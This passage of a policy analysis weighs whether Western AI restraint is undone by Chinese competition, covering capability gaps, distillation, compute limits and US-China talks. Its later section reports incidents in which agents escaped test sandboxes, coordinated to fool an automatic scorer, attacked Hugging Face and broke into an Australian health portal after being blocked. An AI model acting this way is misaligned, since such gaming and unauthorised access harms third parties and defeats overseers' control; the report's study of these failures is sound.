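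Openness still played a part. OpenAI published a report on the July break-in, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. If they had kept these incidents secret, foreign regulators would have had less reason to worry about their own developers' models. Disclosure is therefore one Western safety practice that could make Chinese developers more careful, even if none of them admire it.

### Do foreign customers reward caution?

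A German bank might refuse to use a model unless its developer can produce independent test results. A Chinese company that wanted the bank's business would then have to arrange the tests. Customers like this may have contributed to DeepSeek's decision to pay for a published assessment in November 2026, although the company's motive is unclear.

The evidence that Chinese models put pressure on Western restraint is clearer. After Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for help in July, CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails*, a Reuters report, described fears that American safeguards would drive other customers to Chinese models too. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue responded by calling for "more powerful models without restrictions" for all defenders. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, argued that such restrictions leave legitimate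 defenders worse off as long as attackers can get capable models elsewhere.

Customers also like Chinese models because they can adapt them. According to the Trivium China Podcast, produced by a firm that advises businesses on Chinese policy, roughly 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, meaning versions that users have built on an existing model, are based on Chinese models. A developer that closed its weights for safety would lose some of these users.

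Companies can be cautious without always losing business. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst at Baird, told Reuters that US companies should give different users access to different abilities instead of removing safeguards. OpenAI did something like this when it admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme soon after the attack. This approach helps American companies lose fewer customers, but it gives Chinese companies no reason to copy them, except perhaps where they want to sell to the same cautious buyers.

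### How China answered the call for pacing

The strongest evidence against the idea that Western restraint spreads to China is the Chinese response to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which called for a slowdown and tighter controls on chips and distillation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". On 14 September, when asked about Amodei's views on China, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (quoted in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks*, Global Times, 2026).

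The most serious Chinese objection is about fairness. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models so that the American lead grows. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind and both sides halve their pace. The Chinese developer would need a year to reach the current US level, and US developers would still be ahead by then. If chip controls slowed it further, the gap would widen. From Beijing's point of view, China would be agreeing to stay behind in a technology that Amodei describes as decisive for military power.

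Amodei's case for a longer American lead may persuade people who trust the United States with it, but it gives China little reason to agree.

Later events strengthened the objection. By late November, Trump had rejected the part of Amodei's plan that would slow American developers down. The US Commerce Department, however, had issued new rules on 16 November to limit Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Amodei had asked for a crackdown on this kind of remote access.

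Other critics attacked his motives. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the leaders were trying to turn a short-term advantage into lasting barriers for everyone else. He added that the call suited Anthropic's plans to go public, which had become known the day before. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that audits and compliance rules would hurt smaller companies more than established ones, which can absorb the cost. The newspaper also quoted David Sacks, who had called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to get rules that protect it.

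These suspicions are reasonable, but a company can profit from a slowdown and still be right that one is needed. Global Times also claimed, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. In fact, Anthropic had reported a partial pause two weeks earlier, although it kept signing enormous contracts for computing power.

Chinese developers have commercial interests too. The DeepSeek engineer who rejected pacing because he distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI works for a company that competes with both. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* notes that DeepSeek was then close to raising $12 billion. His argument is one engineer's opinion, not company policy, but it deserves an answer because a slowdown led by a few companies might well leave them with more power over prices and access.

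The Chinese response was also less hostile to safety than the headlines suggested. *China Daily*, another state newspaper, compared the American companies' plan to a club that writes its rules before inviting members. But it also argued that China and the US should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, state security minister Chen Yixin published an essay calling for faster work on systems to prevent and control AI risks, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported.

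Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium, argues on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. That would explain how Beijing could write rules on agents and attack tools while dismissing a slowdown. It also makes some forms of Western restraint easier for China to accept than others. Testing models for dangerous abilities doesn't imply that China should have weaker models, whereas Amodei's version of pacing did.

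His essay was therefore a poor test of whether China would ever match a slowdown. Nobody knows how Beijing would respond if American companies had already paused, the pause could be verified, and no new chip controls came with it. But Beijing's reaction to the essay is evidence against the simpler hope that Chinese developers would follow once the leading American ones said publicly that AI was moving too fast.

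### The government channel

Diplomacy has gone further than the argument over pacing might suggest. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When they met again in Washington in September, they agreed on a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry described the same agreements but called the technology AI.

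The channel could be useful if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing wanted to know quickly whether the US government had ordered it. But the two governments have not publicly defined an "incident" or named the contacts on each side. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash.

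The channel also depends on each side's willingness to admit problems. The Trivium China Podcast suggests that a major security incident might persuade Beijing to restrict open-weight releases, but that, judging by China's handling of Covid-19, the government would be more likely to close itself off than to share what had happened.

#### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards the governments gave different accounts of the meeting. Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced a wider plan at a press conference on 20 November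 (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The Chinese column below follows Global Times (2026), which drew on the state news agency's report of the meeting.

| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Both sides agreed that no major operation should start without a human involved | Xi said AI must always remain under human control; no mention of a military agreement |
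| Joint rules | The two countries will set up "joint guardrails" | Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks; no mention of guardrails |
| Chips | Limits remain, with tighter rules on remote access | Two ministries opposed the new rules |

The accounts don't contradict each other, since a general call for human control could easily include military decisions, and each government may have publicised what suited it. But Bessent is the main source for the military agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. The two governments would at least have to define a "major" operation and agree on what a human has to do to count as involved.

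Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still, as he gave no details of their content or timing. On the day he met Xi, he had told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. None of these accounts mentions inspections, a slower pace of development or a shared limit on dangerous abilities.

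This diplomacy is hard to credit to restraint by Western companies. Trump rejected their call to slow down, and he announced the guardrails while under pressure over growing technology outages at home. Kyle Chan of Brookings and some Chinese commentators both explained the talks by the race itself, but in opposite ways. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead had made him more comfortable with talks. The commentators had argued in July, according to Asia Times, that Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

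Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Chinese critics made much the same complaint about Amodei, but it has not stopped Beijing from taking part. China can join a hotline and talks on testing while still trying to catch up, which Amodei's plan would not have allowed.

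## Would Chinese developers overtake if Western ones slowed down?

A slowdown of a few months would probably shrink the US lead without ending it. The best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind, and they stay that close partly because their developers learn from American models. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. A complete halt of a year or more would be much riskier. These conclusions depend on rough estimates of how much Chinese developers gain by following, which some researchers think are too high.

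### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the capability gap as the number of months since a US model first performed as well as the best current Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

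Estimates of how far Chinese models trail Western ones depend on the test. UK AISI found in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a gap nearly twice as long on tests with secret questions as on public ones. He suspects that Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that new limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

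| Measure | Period | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, best Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch's index, best open-weight models from any country | Since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AISI, leading Chinese open-weight models | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Tveit Ihle, public tests | Before June 2026 | 4 to 6 |
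| Tveit Ihle, private tests | Before June 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Epoch, GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware, possible future gap | November 2026 | Up to 9 |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in March, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The figure comes from user votes on the website Arena, where the best US model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's score. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage means little. On the usual formula, a 39-point lead implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), users preferred GPT-5 to the smaller, cheaper GPT-5-mini by about the same margin,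 although GPT-5-mini does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

The trend is also uncertain. UK AISI's figures show the gap narrowing between 2025 and mid-2026. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found it widening, while the research firm Artificial Analysis found it fairly steady. By November the best US model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though the firm had just changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese scores.

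Release dates can understate the US lead. Suppose a US company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in September and releases it immediately. The releases are five months apart, but the Chinese company was eight months behind. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. Its analysis therefore adds two months to the US lead. This figure is the writer's personal estimate, and it may be a little too high given Z.ai's and Moonshot's recent caution.

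All these figures measure how long ago American developers reached the level Chinese developers are at now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's US level. The two gaps are equal only if Chinese developers now make that progress as fast as American developers did. The main question about a slowdown is whether they could keep up that pace without new American models to follow.

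### How much do Chinese developers gain by following?

ChinaTalk calls the advantage of following "drafting", after the way a cyclist can keep up with less effort by riding close behind another, where there is less wind. Distillation is the best-known form. A follower can also read about methods that have already worked, or wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for a fraction of the price. Stealing secrets or model weights would also count.

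The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both report it, and the reasoning goes like this:

1. The top US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
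3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for Chinese developers, an estimate based partly on experiments in which DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models.

This leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measures. A 16-fold increase in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Distillation recovers 6.5 months, or two doublings, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips.

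The last step has the weakest evidence. Epoch's Anson Ho examined the same R1 experiments and found that distillation's apparent savings in computing power ranged from several-fold on a science test to more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. After looking at other examples, he guessed that distillation could replace several times as much computing power, but probably not ten times, which is consistent with a factor of four.

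Smaller distilled models also perform worse than larger ones. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. A company with too few chips to train and run a large model would therefore gain less from distillation.

Two other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. In a separate report, IFP says countering distillation could add about seven months to the lead, but the figure comes from the US industry, which wants the government's help against copying.

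### How much distillation takes place?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Toner (2026) summarised Anthropic's findings in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, saying that the three companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software by itself.

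Anthropic's September report gave a much larger total of more than 180 million messages, collected by five Chinese companies in five months, and attributed over 151 million of them to Alibaba. The increase may partly reflect better detection, and the counts depend on Anthropic's judgement of which customers were distilling. But independent evidence also shows Chinese developers training on the output of American models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train an Alibaba model.

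The number of messages is a poor measure of how much distillation helps a developer. A few thousand well-chosen solutions to hard problems may improve a model more than millions of routine requests. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that the campaigns Anthropic reported in February likely had very mixed effects, and noted that most distillation is fairly benign work such as cleaning up existing data.

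### What would it cost to limit computing power?

One way the United States could hold back is to limit either the number of chips used to develop AI or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would use up much of the US lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last, so a company that gives up half its chips falls back by only one doubling of computing power.

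As a rough illustration using IFP's figures, if a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth a 13-month lead, halving US computing power would leave an eightfold advantage worth 9.75 months. If Chinese developers still recovered 6.5 months by drafting, the US lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25. But they would have less to copy as the gap narrowed. If they instead recovered half the lead expected from computing power, as they do now, the US lead would be 4.9 months. Under the same two assumptions, cutting US computing power to a quarter would reduce the lead to between zero and 3.25 months.

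This is a one-off loss that would appear gradually as new models came out. The example assumes that US companies' computing power keeps growing at the old rate from its lower level, that the chips they give up don't reach China, and that the past relationship between computing power and capability still holds. It also assumes that halving the chips does not slow the search for better methods, which is doubtful because researchers need chips for their experiments too.

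It is also uncertain how much lead each doubling of computing power provides. IFP's separate report puts the US advantage in computing power at tenfold, apparently comparing the two countries' whole supply instead of their top developers' supply. It estimates the current lead at eight months, or 15 if distillation stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts a lead of only three to six months from a fivefold advantage, and notes that both countries spread their chips among many companies. Dividing each lead by the number of doublings in the matching advantage gives the lead the US would lose if its computing power were halved.

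| Source | US advantage in computing power | Lead it should produce | Cost of halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk | 16 times | 13 months | 3.25 months |
| IFP's separate report | 10 times | 15 months | 4.5 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 times | 12 to 24 months | 3.6 to 7.2 months |
| AI Futures Project | 5 times | 3 to 6 months | 1.3 to 2.6 months |

At the top of the Astral Codex Ten range, halving would eliminate a lead of seven months. But in that case Chinese developers must already be making up about 17 months by other means. If they were doing so mainly by copying, they would struggle to pass the models they were copying.

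Limits on automated research could reduce the US lead more than limits on chips would. The company with the best models can use them to speed up its own work, and Ho expects this to matter much more within a few years. If it does, the US lead would start to grow by itself, and a US company that agreed not to automate its research would give up that growth. Meanwhile, a Chinese company might begin to benefit from automation. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

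### Does it help China if US companies hold back finished models?

ChinaTalk also considers a longer delay before release, in which US companies keep developing at full speed but spend, say, six extra months testing each model before the public can use it. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve or even widen the true US lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to distil each new model, while the American company could use it in its own research.

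The American lead in publicly available models could still shrink. IFP estimates that Chinese companies working entirely alone would be about 13 months behind, so their models would not catch up with American ones released six months late. But if drafting gave them no advantage, their own efforts alone would put them only 6.5 months behind today. A six-month delay would then make the best public models from the two countries almost equal, although the United States would have better unreleased ones.

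US companies would lose some revenue in either case, leaving them less money for their next models. ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost business would go to Chinese companies. But Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after the July attack, which shows that a customer who can't use an American model may well choose a Chinese one.

A delay works only if the company really restricts access. Even a small group of selected customers could include someone who passes on the model's answers, and staff who change jobs can spread research ideas. Still, a delay is the least risky of these options for the US lead.

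### What would happen in a complete halt?

Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. The skier may briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it, and slows down when the boat does. The comparison fits a gentle slowdown in American development but not a halt, because a Chinese company can go on learning from an American model long after its developer has stopped improving it.

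If the US lead is 6.5 months and all US developers stop, Chinese developers continuing at their present pace would catch up in about 6.5 months. Their progress after that would depend on how much of it now comes from copying. The table below is an illustration, and it assumes that a developer can match a model by copying it but not surpass it.

| Value of drafting to Chinese developers | They draw level after | They overtake after |
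|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 2 months | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Nothing | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |

In the first row, Chinese developers would be 13 months behind without American help, so they would need 13 months of their own research to reach the level at which the Americans stopped. In the last row, they reached their current level without American help, so they have no reason to stall when they catch up.

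The first row is probably too optimistic for the United States. A company that has copied a strong model can use it as the starting point for its own training, and Ho notes that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog the leader later. But Chinese developers might slow down before they caught up, because there would be less and less left to copy. Judging by IFP's figures, they would overtake between 6.5 and 13 months into a complete halt.

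Nothing the companies did in 2026 came close to that. OpenAI's widest halt lasted 11 days, which would shorten the US lead by less than half a month even if Chinese developers didn't slow down. If US developers halved their pace instead of stopping, and Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would last about 13 months. The risk of Chinese developers overtaking is therefore a weak argument against short pauses but a strong one against a long halt by US companies alone. Chinese developers would need less time to draw nearly level, which may matter just as much for a danger such as hacking.

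### Is distillation overrated?

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the US company Zyphra, thinks Chinese developers would manage well enough without American models. He has practical experience, since Zyphra also distils other companies' models. He argues that developers mostly use distilled answers to give a model a start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, where another model's answers do not help.

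DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports Millidge, since it did almost as well as R1 in mathematics without learning from worked solutions. He adds that American companies pay for worked solutions too, but from human experts, and that China has plenty of experts who could write them. He thinks Chinese companies distil because it is cheaper and easier.

In Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan calls the distillation campaigns serious but says they do not fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese developers have published real innovations of their own. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and data.

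Millidge makes a good case that Chinese developers could replace distilled data, but doing so would take money and chips. US companies now use more than half their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times, and Chinese companies have far less of it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Losing access to American models would therefore probably slow Chinese developers down without stopping them. Millidge's argument also covers only distillation. Chinese developers would still have learned from OpenAI's o1 that reasoning models were worth building, even if they had never trained on its answers.

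Ho sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to discover more efficient methods faster than companies with many, even though a shortage pushes Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips. The larger companies can run more experiments, and they pay junior researchers roughly twice as much as DeepSeek does. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American companies can adopt them and keep the gap roughly the same.

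### Can the United States cut off the help?

Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder. They hide their models' full reasoning from users and try to detect customers who are collecting answers for training. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has reduced the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now do so in under 1 per cent.

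These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to get round the defences. Even a large reduction may leave a useful amount of data. Ho estimates that MiniMax might have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude and that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. A 90 per cent cut would leave MiniMax with 10 billion, and a 99 per cent cut with 1 billion. But copying a current frontier model would take much more data than copying R1, so such a cut could still hinder MiniMax.

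Hiding a model's reasoning also does less to prevent copying in coding, where Chinese developers are closest to the US frontier. ChinaTalk points out that a customer still sees every file the model edits and every command it runs. A Chinese developer can record those actions, test which ones worked, and train on the successes. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

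Anthropic's defences against distillation may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, even though it now charges for requests that its model refuses as suspected distillation, according to Hindustan Times. The defences are therefore a form of restraint, though they serve Anthropic's commercial interest in the longer term.

The other kind of help is computing power. According to IFP, the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but their advantage in actual use is only tenfold because Chinese companies also get American chips. They buy the permitted ones, smuggle others, and rent the best in foreign data centres. 80,000 Hours says renting is the biggest of these channels. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, accessed through a cloud service.

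The US rules of 16 November 2026 partly targeted this channel. Within weeks, Tom's Hardware cited reports of unused computing capacity in Asian data centres, and of Zhipu delaying releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It is too early to know how large or lasting the effect will be, as Chinese companies have found new routes before. If they lost half their computing power, the US lead would grow by 3.25 months under the conversion used above, the same amount it would shrink if US computing power were halved.

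A longer lead would give US companies more time for a slowdown. Anthropic claims that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and IFP thinks the best case is more than two years. Both organizations want these policies, and both estimates assume unusually good enforcement. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, gives some support to the idea that these policies could lengthen the lead. It describes China as six to eight months behind and increasingly reliant on American technology to stay that close.

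### Could a long pause end China's dependence?

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that they could no longer copy other companies' models through distillation. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, cites two reports on his reasons. One said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The other paraphrased him as saying that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to go further. He accepted that the company would fall behind for a while, which it can afford because it earns plenty of money from its other businesses.

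Most Chinese developers have less money and compete fiercely with one another, so copying American models is usually the sensible choice for them. During a long American pause, there would be no new Claude or GPT to imitate, and a company such as Moonshot would have to pay for its own training data, try riskier ideas and decide for itself what to build next. It might do this badly at first, but if it succeeded, it would no longer slow down when American companies did. Successful defences against distillation could also push it to become less dependent on American models.

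Time would also help Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip performs 2 quadrillion operations a second at the low precision used to run models, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to headline figures in Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, but it and the other top Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Ho thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but he is less sure about what happens after that. A pause of a few months would therefore end long before Chinese chips could catch up, but a pause of several years might give them enough time.

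China's dependence on copying could end suddenly if AI systems learned to build better successors by themselves. AI Under Heaven warns that if a Chinese company managed to distil such a system, China would never need to copy again. That risk is a reason to keep the first such system away from outside users, and perhaps to slow down before building it. Some researchers at Chinese companies doubt that distillation would be enough, because self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that a company used to copying would lack. If they are right, ByteDance may be better prepared than the rivals now ahead of it.

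## Which risks can a developer reduce whatever its rivals do?

A developer can make its own AI systems less likely to act against its intentions. If OpenAI stops its agents from breaking into other people's computers, those break-ins don't happen, whether or not DeepSeek takes the same care. This restraint needs no promise from China and doesn't depend on who is ahead, so the argument about Chinese competitors is weakest here. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic did attack organisations that had no part in the companies' work.

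### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to message one another and reach the internet, and many of them attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The agents also took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

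OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, study the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected it to reject correct answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. But of the 533 agents active on the shared message board as the attack spread, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

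OpenAI blames the agents' habits of cheating, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. It had also run these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. One of its teams noticed some of the forbidden behaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so their report does not confirm OpenAI's account of either.

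OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a Claude model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The three models involved reacted differently when they saw signs that a target was real.

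| Model | What it did | When the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

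Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. But a wrong setting does not explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges an August report from UK AISI that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it was supposed to have access. The distinction matters little to the argument about rivals, because Anthropic could have checked the connection, or trained the model to stop, without anyone else's help.

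Anthropic's first search also missed a batch of records. SecurityWeek reports that, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January 2026. METR is now investigating the incidents independently, under an agreement that Anthropic says will initially run for eight weeks.

The Australian case did less damage but was more worrying in one way, because the agent was not taking a hacking test. In June, OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in and read non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information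 Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach nearly three months after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The email went unread for almost 36 hours (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that without the email the breach might never have become known. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue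 agents by Australian inquiry*).

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and none depended on a Chinese model. Competition may still have played an indirect part. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet. The record also doesn't show that Chinese agents behave better. Most of these cases are known only because the American companies searched for them and published what they found. The known Chinese cases include Kimi K3's escape from a British test.

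### How much would rivals have to undo?

If developers' risks are independent, one developer can lower the total risk by reducing its own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Western developer and a Chinese one each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that both avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the total risk is 19 per cent. If the Western developer halves its own risk to 5 per cent, the chance that both avoid disaster rises to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent, and the total risk falls to 14.5 per cent.

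Total risk falls by 4.5 percentage points even though the Chinese developer has done nothing. The Chinese developer's risk would have to rise from 10 to about 14.7 per cent to cancel that gain. Each extra percentage point of Chinese risk adds 0.95 points to total risk, so a rise from 10 to 11 per cent would cancel about 21 per cent of the gain. That 21 per cent would count as leakage only if the rise were a response to the Western developer's caution.

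The benefit depends on how dangerous the rival already is. In each row of this table, the Western developer cuts its own risk from 10 to 5 per cent.

| Rival's risk | Total risk before | Total risk after | Gain | Rival's risk that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 14.5% | 4.5 points | 14.7% |
| 50% | 55% | 52.5% | 2.5 points | 52.6% |
| 90% | 91% | 90.5% | 0.5 points | 90.5% |

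Making OpenAI safer would do little good if a Chinese company is nearly certain to cause a disaster so large that a second one would add no further harm. Break-ins by AI agents are different because each has its own victims. If two companies' agents each attack 20 organisations a year and one company halves its number, ten fewer organisations are attacked, whatever the other company does.

A rival's risk might rise by almost half if, for example, the rival saw a chance to win and cut its own precautions. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the follower did this when the leader became slightly more careful. A long American pause might have that effect on a Chinese company, but it is hard to see why better monitoring of OpenAI's internal tests would.

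Customers could also move to the rival and use its less reliable agents. If risk grew in proportion to use, the rival's business would have to grow by about half to offset the careful company's reduction in risk, and all of that growth would have to come from customers driven away by the company's precautions. Safeguards that refuse legitimate requests do drive some customers away, as Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 showed. Training an agent not to attack strangers is unlikely to drive customers away, and some would presumably prefer such an agent.

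Leakage could even be negative if a slower leader left Chinese developers less to copy. If this cut the Chinese developer's risk from 10 to 9 per cent in the first example, the total risk would fall to about 13.6 per cent instead of 14.5.

### Why the leader's risk comes first

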